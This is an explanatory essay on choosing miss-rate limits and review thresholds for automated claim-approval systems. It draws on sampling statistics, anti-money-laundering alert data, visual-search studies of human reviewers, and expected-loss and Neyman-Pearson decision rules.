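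Real invoices fall somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of cases per group and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the outcomes within a group are. With ten invoices per supplier and ρ = 0.2, the 300 cases are worth about 107 independent ones, and the bound is 2.8%. A clean test can't be used to estimate ρ, because it has no misses to check for clustering. The company can estimate ρ from earlier versions that did miss cases. If it has no such record, it should count suppliers instead of invoices.

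The company can also avoid much of the problem by choosing cases well. Three hundred invoices from 300 suppliers are better evidence than the same number from 30. If the company draws the cases at random, with equal probability, from all of last year's cases needing review, the bound holds for last year however the cases cluster. The OCC requires its examiners to sample this way and to apply a result only to the period they sampled. The bound doesn't extend to next year, when new suppliers will bring new templates that the sample doesn't contain.

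Many test sets consist largely of difficult cases that somebody wrote or selected. Passing them is a good sign, but examiners call this judgmental sampling, and the OCC forbids them to calculate a bound from it because nobody can say what population the cases represent. The formula also requires that nobody has tuned the system on the test cases and that the same case always gets the same decision. Neither can be safely assumed for a language model.

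### A larger test that allows a few misses

A company can show a miss rate below 1% without requiring zero misses, by running a larger test and allowing a fixed number of them. A system with a 1% miss rate has just under a 5% chance of passing any one of the four tests in the table, so all four offer the same protection against a bad system. They differ in how likely a good system is to pass, where "good" here means a 0.2% miss rate.

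| Cases needing review | Misses allowed | System with a 0.2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% |
| 773 | 3 | 93% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 98% |

The zero-miss test rejects the good system almost half the time. The largest test nearly always accepts it but needs three and a half times as many cases. Reliability engineers also find that larger tests better distinguish good products from bad ones when the permitted share of failures stays constant. In an example from ReliaSoft's *Using OC Curves in Design of Reliability Tests*, a product that fails 28% of the time has a 43% chance of passing a test of 10 items with two failures allowed, but only a 22% chance of passing a test of 30 items with six allowed.

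The company has to choose the sample size and the allowance before it starts, because increasing both after a failure gives a bad system another chance to pass. An older plan for loan examiners, *Sequential Sampling for Homogenous Assets for Low-Risk Institutions*, has this problem. The examiner reviews 15 loans and stops if all are in order. If not, the sample grows to 25 loans with one exception allowed, then to 34 with two and 43 with three. The plan's stated confidence is 90%, and each of the four tests, taken separately, does give a group of loans with a 15% exception rate slightly less than a 10% chance of passing. But a group that fails one test can still pass a later one, so its chance of passing over the whole sequence is about 19%. The OCC's handbook, by contrast, requires a new sample if examiners need to test more items, and prohibits changing the tolerated rate once they have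 selected the sample.

Many managers will find the larger tests harder to defend, because the company would be releasing a system documented to have wrongly approved up to five identifiable claims. An auditor may ask why nobody fixed those errors first. Fixing them would produce a different system, which would need a new test. But a test of 299 cases with no misses is no better evidence about the miss rate. It gives the same 1% upper bound, and a system that missed five of 1,049 cases might well have passed it.

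The better argument for the zero-miss test is that it needs fewer cases. At 200 cases needing review a month, the company can collect 299 in six or seven weeks, while 1,049 take more than five months. It may reasonably prefer the quicker test if it accepts that a system with a 0.2% miss rate will fail the test 45% of the time.

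## The cost in false positives

The company can reduce its wrongful approvals without buying better software by lowering the threshold for sending claims to reviewers. The first reductions cost little, but to catch the last few wrongful claims, the company may have to pay people to read most of the harmless ones.

### Why the last few claims cost the most

Suppose the system gives every claim a risk score. Scores vary within both groups, the harmless claims and those that need review. Some harmless claims, for example, have a blurred receipt or an unfamiliar merchant. Assume that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and that harmless claims average 0 while claims that need review average 3.

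Software like this would be fairly good. Given one random claim from each group, it would score the one needing review higher 98% of the time. But the two curves overlap, so some claims that need review score lower than some harmless ones.

With the threshold at 3, the system misses half of the 200 claims that need review and escalates only 13 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Lowering it to 2 catches another 68 claims and adds 210 needless reviews, about three for each additional claim caught. Most of the claims that need review score above 2 and most of the harmless ones score below it, so each further step down catches fewer additional claims that need review and escalates more harmless ones.

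Write Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. With the threshold at *t*, the miss rate and false-positive rate are

*m* = Φ(*t* − 3) and *f* = 1 − Φ(*t*).

Choosing a miss rate therefore fixes the threshold, and the threshold fixes the false-positive rate.

| Miss rate | Threshold | False-positive rate | Needless reviews a month | Added reviews per extra claim caught | Automation rate |
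|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.36 | 8.8% | 860 | – | 90% |
| 1% | 0.67 | 25% | 2,450 | 200 | 73% |
| 0.1% | −0.09 | 54% | 5,250 | 1,600 | 45% |
| 0.01% | −0.72 | 76% | 7,490 | 12,400 | 23% |

The fifth column compares each row with the one above. Lowering the miss rate from 0.1% to 0.01% adds about 2,200 needless reviews a month and catches one more claim every five or six months. No threshold brings the miss rate to zero, because a bell curve has no lower end. If the company also requires the system to approve 70% of claims automatically, it can achieve a miss rate of 1% but not 0.1%.

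These numbers depend on how far apart the average scores are and how widely the scores are spread. If the averages were four standard deviations apart, a miss rate of 0.1% would lead to 1,780 needless reviews a month instead of 5,250. The assumption of equal spread may be too optimistic, since the problems in claims that need review range from a missing guest list to an invented supplier. If the scores of these claims were 1.5 times as spread out as those of harmless claims, a miss rate of 1% would mean about 6,740 needless reviews a month instead of 2,450. The last row of the table is the least reliable because it depends on the lowest-scoring 1 in 10,000 claims that need review, and the company receives a claim that low only about once every four years.

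Real scores may not follow bell curves. When Allen and Hatfield used conventional text-matching formulas to compare names and addresses, true matches and near misses both tended to score high. Raising the threshold from 80 to 95 made the alerts more precise but sharply reduced the share of true matches found. Scores from language models clustered near 0 and 100, so moving the threshold between 80 and 95 made little difference. The models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best conventional method and found 11% more of the true matches.

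Better separation can thus reduce both errors at once, which moving a threshold cannot do. However, half of the 2,756 test comparisons were true matches by design, whereas true matches are rare at a bank. Clustered scores also leave less room to adjust the threshold. If a model scores a true match at 3 out of 100, the system can catch it only by escalating most of the non-matches too.

### One claim can decide the workload

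A company that wants no misses in its test usually looks at the scores first, then sets the threshold just below the lowest-scoring claim that needs review. The other 199 claims then don't affect the threshold.

The lowest of 200 scores varies a lot from one sample to the next. In the bell-curve model, a typical test would put the threshold at about 0.3, which means 3,750 needless reviews a month. But one test in ten would lead to fewer than 2,300, and one in ten to more than about 5,970. The software and the mix of claims are the same each time, so the company could need twice as many reviewers because its test happened to contain one odd claim.

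A larger test estimates the miss rate more precisely, but it is also more likely to include a claim that needs review and has a very low score. A test with 2,995 claims needing review, enough to support a 0.1% limit on the miss rate, typically results in 6,780 needless reviews a month.

Labelling mistakes can have the same effect. Suppose an annotator marks a harmless claim as needing review. If that claim has the median score for harmless claims, the system has to escalate the 4,900 harmless claims that score higher to avoid "missing" it. With four such mistakes among the 200 labels, the company would have to review at least 7,840 harmless claims on average, because four-fifths of harmless claims score above the lowest of four chosen at random. This result holds for any score without ties, not just for the bell curves, as long as the annotator's mistakes are unrelated to the score.

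The company should therefore have someone reread the lowest-scoring claim before lowering the threshold for everyone. If the label is wrong, correcting it could save thousands of reviews a month. The same person should also check some low-scoring claims labelled harmless, because correcting only the labels that make the system look bad would bias the test in its favour.

Sometimes a claim's label is right but its score is unhelpful. The $58 taxi fare looks like any other except that it exceeds the $50 limit. A fixed rule can catch it without affecting other claims, while a score threshold low enough to catch it would also escalate a large share of the harmless taxi fares.

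### How many alerts are false

The best-known figure from banking is that 90–95% of transaction-monitoring alerts are false positives. According to The Paypers (2026), the software company FIS quoted it in October 2026 when it launched a tool for investigating alerts, and credited it to the research firm Datos Insights (2023). Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software vendor's site, credits the same range to a report by the accounting firm PwC. A 2010 survey by ACAMS, a professional body for anti-money-laundering staff, had already found a similar number. It reported that fewer than 10% of alerts typically led to an investigation (*The Effectiveness of Transaction Monitoring*, 2010).

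According to PwC's (2019) outline of the monitoring process, banks count an alert as a false positive if the analyst doesn't consider it suspicious. The 90–95% is therefore best read as the share of alerts that analysts close, including any they close by mistake. The false-positive rate is instead the share of harmless cases that are flagged. In the model above, when the miss rate is 1%, the false-positive rate is 25%, but 93% of escalated claims are false positives.

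The share depends on what counts as a true positive. The accounting firm EY (2018) asked banks what happened to their alerts, mostly in their European operations. A bank files a suspicious activity report to tell the authorities about a suspect transaction.

| Outcome of alert | Retail banking | Corporate banking | Wealth management | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity report | 14% | 6% | 1% | 0.2% |
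| Worth investigating, but taken no further | 9.1% | 10% | 14% | 6.2% |
| Raised because of a data error | 1.1% | 15% | 0.3% | 9% |
| Closed at first review as not worth raising | 75.7% | 69% | 84.7% | 84.6% |

If only alerts that led to a report count as true positives, 86% of retail banking alerts were false. If alerts that deserved investigation also count, the share falls to 77%. In wealth management, the same change lowers the share from 99% to 85%. The second definition is closer to what matters for automated approval, which is whether a person needed to look at the case.

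The largest count comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a study by a trade group that represents large US banks and wants lighter reporting rules. In 2017, 19 of its members reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or four for every 100 alerts. The share of useful alerts may be somewhat higher, since one report can cover several alerts. Among the banks that kept records, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. By that standard, fewer than two alerts in a thousand were true positives, though this standard misses any report that an investigator used without contacting the bank. McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) estimates that the authorities act on 10–20% of reports, but also that over 90% of alerts are false at most banks.

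None of these studies can show how many suspicious transactions raised no alert. Protiviti (2023), a consulting firm, warns banks against adjusting their monitoring based only on the ratio of alerts to reports. A bank could improve that ratio by switching off every rule except its most productive one, while missing much more suspicious activity.

The share of false alerts is even higher in sanctions screening. Payment providers reported to the European Commission, for its 2022 impact assessment on instant payments, that their screening flagged between 0.4% and 9.4% of cross-border instant payments and that as many as 99.8% of the alerts were false. A European Commission factsheet (2022) gives only the worst case, stating that providers reject 9.4% of these payments and that 99.8% of the rejections are wrong.

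The share of alerts that are false is so high mainly because true matches are rare. The US banks in the Bank Policy Institute study reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, when they screened wires and accounts. At that rate, a system that stopped only 0.4% of payments would raise about 10,000 alerts for each true match.

### Reviewers' time and customers' delay

If an expense reviewer needs five minutes per claim, the needless reviews take 72 hours a month at a miss rate of 5%, or about half a full-time job. At a miss rate of 0.01%, they take 624 hours a month, or about four full-time jobs. The last step in the table requires 12,400 reviews for each extra claim caught, which takes more than 1,000 hours.

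In EY's survey, the first review of alerts made up 67% of bank investigators' activity, and more detailed investigation made up 22%. The first review is a routine check, largely to remove obvious false positives. According to research that FIS cites, analysts spend 40–60% of their investigation time assembling data before they start to analyse it.

Nobody seems to have a reliable total for the industry. FIS cites an estimate of $35–40 billion a year for anti-money-laundering operations in the United States alone, while *Accuracy, consistency, efficiency* (Katkov, 2022) puts worldwide spending at $26.4 billion in 2021. A year or two of growth is unlikely to explain that gap, so the estimates probably count different things. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's study reported more concrete figures, over 14,000 staff and about $2.4 billion, but these cover all their anti-money-laundering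 compliance, including work unrelated to false alerts.

Changing a reporting threshold can change the workload considerably. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, doubling the $10,000 threshold for cash transactions and the $5,000 threshold for suspicious ones would have reduced cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018. These figures don't show how many of the eliminated reports would have been useful.

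Automation makes the reviewers' share of the cost more visible. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by a software executive, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. The language model accounted for 20–25%. A company that compares vendors on software price may therefore be comparing the smaller part of the cost.

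OpenSanctions argues that false positives in screening become cheap if a language model, instead of a person, reads the alert and the background information. This is right about the cost, but a model that closes alerts without a person is itself an automated approval system with its own miss rate. A company using such a model would have to include the alerts it wrongly closes in its count of false negatives.

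An analyst who is unsure about an alert may also find it safer to file a suspicious activity report than to explain later why they closed the alert. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* cites a Bank Policy Institute survey in which banks said each report takes 21.4 hours, compared with an official estimate of about two. The authorities then have to read the reports. Thomson Reuters Institute's *More SARs, not better ones* says that filings are reaching record highs and predicts that AI agents will increase them dramatically.

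False positives make customers wait. An employee whose taxi fare goes to a reviewer gets their money a few days late, which is annoying but rarely serious. With instant payments, even a short delay defeats the purpose. The European Commission found that providers could not check sanctions alerts quickly enough, so they either did not make the payment or sent it as an ordinary transfer. Each percentage point of rejected cross-border payments represented about 150,000 payments that did not reach the payee as intended. Some providers said the problem had contributed to their decision to delay offering instant payments across borders, so it also affected customers whose payments nobody had flagged.

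A queue lengthens the delay for everyone in it. A vendor's case study in American Banker describes a large North American bank with a backlog of 20,000 sanctions name alerts and no budget to hire more staff. The bank now handles 600 to 800 new alerts a day. At that pace, clearing the backlog alone would have taken 25 to 33 days, and any true match in it would have waited with the rest.

The delays also affect some customers more than others. A customer whose name resembles a listed one can trigger an alert with every payment, unless the bank has put them on its false hit list. An average delay across all customers would not show this difference.

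### What the reviewers miss

Escalating a claim prevents a wrongful payment only if the reviewer notices the problem. If a reviewer approves a claim without noticing why it needed review, the company pays it just as it would have without them. Counting these failures as well gives

total misses = automatic misses + (escalated cases needing review × reviewer miss rate).

The table applies this to the 200 claims that need review each month, with reviewers who miss 5% or 20% of those they receive.

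| System's miss rate | Automatic misses | Total if reviewers miss 5% | Total if reviewers miss 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 19.5 | 48.0 |
| 1% | 2 | 11.9 | 41.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 10.2 | 40.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 10.0 | 40.0 |

Even if the system never misses, careful reviewers still miss ten cases a month, and careless ones miss 40. Once the system's miss rate is down to 1%, reviewers account for nearly all the remaining misses, and lowering the threshold further can prevent at most two a month.

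The extra workload can easily cancel that gain. Going from 1% to 0.1% more than doubles the number of claims to read. If that raises the reviewers' miss rate from 5% to 5.9%, total misses stay the same. With any larger increase, the company pays for 2,800 more reviews a month and wrongly approves more claims than before.

The formula also makes low thresholds look better than they are, because it uses the same reviewer miss rate for every claim. A lower threshold adds claims that the software scored low, often because they look ordinary. They may well look ordinary to a reviewer too, and both the software and the reviewer would miss the invented invoice with a genuine order number.

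Furst warns that reviewers can miss real alerts among a great many false ones, which is often called alert fatigue. Psychologists have studied one likely cause, the rarity of real targets. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. WBUR (2011) gives an example with 20 bags containing weapons. A typical participant would miss about four of them among 40 bags, but eight or nine among 1,000 bags, a prevalence of 2%.

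Lowering the threshold reduces the share of claims in the expense reviewers' queue that need review. The share is 18% at a system miss rate of 5%, 7.5% at 1%, and 2.6% at 0.01%. The last figure is hardly higher than it would be if the company had no software and people read every claim.

Two years after Wolfe's study, Fleck and Mitroff reproduced the effect in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* and then eliminated most of it. Their 20 observers looked for a tool among up to 18 blurred photographs of objects such as toys, fruit and birds. Each did 1,400 searches, with a tool present in 50%, 10% or 2% of them. Half the observers could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

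| Searches containing a tool | Misses without a correction key | Misses with a correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Without the key, misses tripled as tools became rarer, even though the researchers had warned everyone that tools would be rare and that they should not answer "absent" automatically. With the key, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had answered too quickly. Each group had only ten observers, so the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate effect. Fleck and Mitroff also acknowledged later results from Wolfe's group, in which penalising fast answers slowed people down but left miss rates fairly high.

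The two groups' results would lead the expense company to opposite decisions. Suppose the 10% figures apply to reviewers when the system's miss rate is 1%, and the 2% figures apply when it is 0.01%. Lowering the threshold then raises total misses from about 40 a month to 62 if reviewers behave like the group without the correction key, but reduces them from 22 to 20 if they behave like the group with it. The laboratory figures shouldn't be taken as a forecast for people reading expense claims, but whether misses rise or fall matters, and the company can influence that by letting reviewers reopen a claim before the payment is sent, which gives them something like the correction key.

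The effect of rarity on experts who take their time is less certain. Fleck and Mitroff's observers averaged less than three seconds per search, while a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 study of radiology readers that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. Wolfe disagrees, at least about breast cancer screening. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, he suggests that about half of the cancers missed in screening are missed because they are rare, and that people have little voluntary control over the effect. He adds that his own mammography study used specially chosen cases and does not measure a hospital's overall performance. A reviewer who clicks through name alerts is probably closer to the laboratory observers, and an investigator who spends an hour on one customer to the radiologist.

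Some types of case are far rarer than the average for the queue. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screened baggage for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professional screeners whose jobs were at stake, but a reviewer who notices missing guest lists every day may still be much worse at noticing the year's only payment to a sanctioned company, and their average miss rate would hardly show it.

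A second review helps less when people miss the same things again, as they tend to do. If two reviewers each miss 20% of cases, both will miss only 4% if their errors are independent. In the eye-tracking experiment reported in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, participants saw the same displays twice. They missed a target both times in 4.8% of cases with one kind of display, about what chance would produce, and in 17.8% with the other. The same person looked twice in that experiment, so a different second reviewer might do better, though not if both reviewers have the same training and blind spots.

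Reviewers may also defer to the software. The FIS tool assembles the evidence for an alert and recommends a decision, which an analyst must confirm before the case closes. Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the tool, projects that it will cut the time for a first review by more than 90%. An analyst who used to spend 20 minutes on an alert would then spend less than two, which may leave no time to question the summary after reading it.

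The effect on the expense company would depend on how often reviewers reject bad advice. Suppose the system escalates 198 of the 200 claims, and an assistant of this kind wrongly recommends approving 20 of them. If reviewers accept 12 of those recommendations and miss 5% of the other 178 claims, the company misses about 23 claims a month instead of 12, counting the 2 that the system didn't escalate. Amalgamated Bank's projections cover only the time saved. To find out whether its reviewers still catch errors, a company would have to record how often they overrule wrong recommendations.

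## Zero false negatives or lowest expected loss

A company that knows what needless reviews cost may still insist on zero false negatives. It usually does so because some misses do severe or unlawful harm, nobody can reliably put a price on that harm, reviews are cheap and easy to undo, and a simple rule is harder to weaken under commercial pressure. The main alternative is to put a price on misses anyway and minimise the expected loss. A third approach is to limit the miss rate and keep needless reviews as low as that limit allows.

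### The case for zero

The argument for zero false negatives applies only to the most serious claims. A payment to a sanctioned company can be illegal, and money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered. A finance director who budgets for two such payments a year seems to be planning to break the law. Most of the 200 claims that need review each month are not this serious, and reviewers will let some cases through even among those that are.

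Zero false negatives can be defended as a long-term goal, but it doesn't help a company decide whether it may use a particular system now, because no available system can reach it. Sweden made zero road deaths and serious injuries its long-term goal in 1997 and kept its roads open in the meantime. A company with a similar goal investigates every miss as a fault and never counts it toward an allowed number of misses.

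The price of a miss is often a guess. Apple's settlement over its Slovenian developer works out at about $9,900 for each of the 47 payments, but that leaves out lawyers, staff time and reputation, and another company might have paid nothing or far more. Lonkar advises using money estimates only where evidence supports them, and otherwise reporting severity classes and event rates. But the choice of threshold implies a price even if nobody states one. In the bell-curve model, the last step down in the threshold added 12,400 needless reviews for each extra claim caught. At $5 a review, a company that takes that step is paying $62,000 per extra claim. The defender's best answer is that stating a figure can also do harm, because people will keep defending $5,000 after they have forgotten it was a guess.

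Reviewing one claim is cheap, but a queue that keeps four full-time staff busy is expensive. Human review is more affordable for small classes that software can recognise easily. For example, if 30 invoices a month carry new bank details for an existing supplier, the company can have people read them all for $150 a month.

Commercial pressure is the most practical of the four reasons. A team that wants a higher automation rate can argue that a miss costs $2,500 instead of $5,000, and few people outside the team will notice that this doubles the risk the system may accept. A requirement of zero is harder to negotiate, but the pressure may instead affect the definition of "needing review", the choice of test cases or the reporting of misses.

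There is some evidence from building sites that zero-accident policies can fail to make work safer. Sherratt and Dainty (2017), in *UK construction safety*, compared four years of official accident data with the safety policies of major contractors. Work on projects with a zero-accident policy appeared to carry a slightly higher risk of a fatal or life-changing accident. They urge caution about the finding, and contractors with such policies may also take on more dangerous work. They also suggest that zero policies may limit chances to learn. This problem is less likely at a release gate, where an evaluator counts the misses against labelled cases. It is more likely after release, because the people best placed to report a miss may have promised that there would be none.

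### The expected-loss rule

Suppose a claim has probability *p* of needing review. A review costs *c*, a miss costs *L*, and reviewers catch a share *s* of the claims needing review that reach them. Approving the claim automatically costs *pL* on average. Escalating it costs *c*, plus (1 − *s*)*pL* for the problems that the reviewer overlooks. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

*c* + (1 − *s*)*pL* < *pL*, that is, when *p* > *c* / (*sL*).

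With *c* = $5, *L* = $5,000 and *s* = 0.9, the cut-off is 0.11%. The company should escalate any claim with more than about a 1-in-900 chance of needing review.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining two probability reports, uses the version with perfect reviewers and describes it as the standard cost-loss model, citing sources going back to 1977. It also measures the regret from each mistake, which is *c* for a needless review and *L* − *c* for a miss, because someone with foresight would still have paid *c* to review the bad case. For the expense company, these regrets are $5 and $4,995.

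The review cost is easier to find. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, multiplies the reviewers' total time by their hourly rate. A five-minute review at $60 an hour costs $5. If waiting harms the customer, the company should add the cost of that harm to *c*.

The table applies the rule to the bell-curve model from the previous section, with *c* and *s* fixed. It counts automatic misses but not reviewers' misses.

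| Cost of a miss | Escalate when risk exceeds | Needless reviews a month | Automatic misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1.1% | 950 | 107 |
| $5,000 | 0.11% | 2,920 | 16 |
| $50,000 | 0.011% | 5,820 | 1.4 |
| $500,000 | 0.0011% | 8,260 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 9,800 | 0 |

The cut-off stays above zero for any finite cost of a miss, however large, so a target of literally zero false negatives implies that *L* is unlimited. An unlimited loss is implausible for a missing guest list, and even for a sanctions breach it implies that the company should spend any sum to make the next breach slightly less likely.

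The rule also depends on what reviewers can see. For invented invoices that look regular, *s* may be close to zero. At *s* = 0.001 the cut-off is 100%, so escalation never pays, although the fraud costs as much as before. The company would do better to spend the money on checking that somebody did the work.

Lonkar's condition for review looks different but rests on the same comparison. It recommends review when

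*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*,

where *q* is the probability that the system's output is correct and *r* is the probability that an error remains after review. Writing *p* for 1 − *q* turns this into *p* > *r* + *c*/*L*. The two rules agree exactly if *r* = (1 − *s*)*p*, meaning that the only errors left after review are the system's own errors that the reviewer failed to catch. That suits approvals, because a reviewer can't turn a harmless claim into a wrongful approval. Lonkar is concerned with reading documents, where a reviewer who retypes an amount can introduce a new error. If *r* is then 0.1% for every document, the cut-off with the same costs is 0.2%, and even an unlimited *L* brings it down only to 0.1%. Below that level, review would add more errors than it removed.

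### How well a system knows its own risk

A cut-off of 0.11% is useful only if the system can tell a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.5%. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) had this difficulty with a much higher cut-off in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. Their model predicted whether the Columbia River would be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They assigned a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert's review. If reviewers make no mistakes, an expert should therefore check a "safe" prediction if its chance of error exceeds 1%, but a "warm" prediction only if that chance exceeds 33%.

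Having an expert check every day would have meant a loss of at least 1 a day. A simple rule based on the model's confidence reduced that to 0.416. Yu and his co-authors also built a risk estimator from six signals. It ranked the model's errors slightly better, but its loss was 0.567 because it sent more days to review. It had to estimate risks near 1% from only 1,195 examples. The expense company's cut-off is nine times lower, at 0.11%, so the company would have to label about 9,000 claims with that true risk to find even ten that need review.

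A further problem is that language models can differ widely in when they choose to escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked them whether to act on it or escalate. Without information about costs, GPT-5-mini's implicit cut-off for acting was an accuracy of about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano's was 91%. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models' behaviour implied overconfidence in 66% of 304 comparisons.

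They also prove that a constant bias moves the effective cut-off by the same amount. If the expense system underestimates every risk by 0.1 percentage points, it will approve claims with a true risk of up to 0.21%, nearly twice the limit the company intended.

Stating the losses can help. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, and allowed it more reasoning, it chose the option with the lower expected loss 87% of the time instead of 65%. A different model did so almost 100% of the time after fine-tuning, but only when the prompt supplied the accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. The training had taught it the arithmetic but not how to estimate the accuracy, which is harder.

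The cautious side therefore has a better argument than the supposedly infinite loss from a miss. Where a system's risk estimates are unreliable, escalating every case can produce the lowest loss. When Yu and colleagues applied their river model to ten new stations, a check for unfamiliar data sent every case to review. This produced the lowest loss at eight of the stations, but only if reviewers were assumed to be perfect and unlimited in number. An expense company could reasonably do the same with invoices from a country it has never dealt with.

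### From errors to dollars

OpenAI's receipt guide shows how a company can price errors with fairly crude figures. Its hypothetical company processes a million receipts a year, of which 5% need an audit. An audit costs $2, and failing to audit a receipt that needed it costs $30 on average. The existing staff catch 97% of the receipts that need an audit, wrongly audit 2% of the rest and cost $0.20 per receipt to run. The annual cost is then

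$2 × audits + $30 × missed audits + processing.

The table uses the guide's formula. The last two rows, which the guide doesn't include, leave out processing.

| | Audits | Missed audits | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing staff | 67,500 | 1,500 | $380,000 |
| First AI version | 122,900 | 6,250 | $443,000 |
| Later AI version, no misses in test | 129,200 | 0 | $261,000 |
| Approve everything | 0 | 50,000 | $1,500,000 |
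| Audit everything | 1,000,000 | 0 | $2,000,000 |

Auditing every receipt to reach zero false negatives would be the most expensive policy in the table. It costs more than approving every receipt because a $2 audit is worthwhile only if it has more than a 6.7% chance of preventing a $30 loss, and the average receipt has a 5% chance of needing an audit.

The same method helps engineers decide what to fix. The first version got the merchant's name wrong on 85% of receipts, but this cost nothing because it never changed an audit decision. It also overlooked about half of the handwritten "X" marks, and about half of those errors led to a missed audit. If 1% of receipts carry an "X", these errors cause 2,500 missed audits a year, at a cost of $75,000.

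The dollar figures are uncertain because they rest on only 20 test receipts, eight of which needed an audit. One more missed audit would add $175,000 to the estimated annual cost, and one more false alarm would add $158,000. The guide also seems to be off by one receipt. It lists the cost of two false alarms among the 12 receipts that needed no audit as $475,000, but its formula gives $317,000 for two and $475,000 for three.

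OpenAI also warns that the later version's true miss rate will be above the zero observed. With no misses in eight cases, the exact 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 31%, which would raise the annual cost to about $699,000. But if the false-alarm estimate is right, the system is cheaper than the existing staff at any miss rate below 8.5%. Testing 34 independent cases with no misses would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that threshold.

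The $30 average works here because no single receipt can ruin the company. If most misses cost $5 and a few cost $100,000, a single average would put the cut-off too low for the trivial cases and far too high for the serious ones. The company would need a separate *L* for each class.

### A limit on misses

Some harms resist pricing altogether. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the example of disease screening, where errors cause anxiety and pain. An organisation in this position can set a limit on the more serious error and minimise the other. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, after the theory of hypothesis testing, and *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers began applying it to classification only in this century. Papers on the subject usually call the serious error "type I". For an approval system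 it is the miss, so the problem becomes

minimise the false-positive rate, subject to a miss rate of at most α.

Here α is the risk limit. A literal zero target is the special case α = 0.

A company can apply the limit without knowing the exact risk of each claim, which is the hardest part of the expected-loss rule. It needs only scores that rank risky claims above harmless ones and enough labelled cases to measure the miss rate at a given threshold. It can use the tests described earlier and compare the upper confidence bound directly with α. A company that demands zero misses in a test of 299 cases is already using a limit of 1%, though it may not have stated one.

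The objection is that choosing an α of 1% rather than 0.5% can be as arbitrary as choosing *L*. One way to check a limit is to work out how much a miss would have to cost for that limit to be the best choice. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) treats limits and weighted costs as separate ways of handling unequal errors, but the two are closely related, and *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses weighted costs to solve problems with limits. In the bell-curve model, with $5 reviews and reviewers who catch 90%, a limit of 1% is best if a miss costs about $3,300, and a limit of 0.1% is best if it costs about $32,000. Managers who can't say what a miss costs may still be able to say that $32,000 is far too high for a missing guest list and too low for a payment to a sanctioned company.

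The limit is also hard to guarantee. *Tightening Control* points out that a classifier designed to approach the ideal one as data accumulate is not guaranteed to stay within the limit in any finite sample. A company that aims for exactly 1% will sometimes exceed it, so it has to aim lower. The algorithms that enforce a limit differ mainly in how they choose that margin.

Lonkar combines limits with costs. The organisation first excludes every threshold at which the upper bound for a critical error exceeds its limit, or at which reviewers would receive more cases than they can handle. It then picks the remaining threshold with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the expense company sets a limit of 1% and can review at most 30% of claims. Ignoring sampling error, it can choose any threshold that escalates between 26.5% and 30% of claims. The expected-loss rule with *L* = $5,000 would escalate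 31%, so the company should escalate the full 30%. With a limit of 0.1%, the system would have to escalate more than half of all claims, so no threshold qualifies and, under Lonkar's approach, the system may not run unattended.

This combination seems the most defensible. It sets a firm limit on grave errors and handles the rest by minimizing expected loss. It also forces the company to acknowledge when it doesn't have the staff to meet that limit.

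### People miss cases too

The staff in OpenAI's example miss 3% of the receipts that need an audit. If a company already accepts that rate, its acceptance is a strong argument against requiring software to miss none, but vendors can easily overstate this argument.

Suppose the expense company's reviewers now read all 10,000 claims and miss 5% of those that matter, or ten a month. A vendor offers a system that misses 1%. If the reviewers still miss 5% of what it escalates, total misses rise to about 12 a month, even though the system's own miss rate is a fifth of the reviewers'.

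To break even, the reviewers' miss rate has to fall to about 4%. That is plausible, since they would read about 2,650 claims instead of 10,000, and a larger share of those would have problems. In the same total hours, they could spend almost 19 minutes on each claim instead of five. If the company measures the whole process and finds eight misses a month instead of the previous ten, requiring zero misses would keep the worse process in place. The company shouldn't expect that improvement if it cuts the review team in proportion to the queue.

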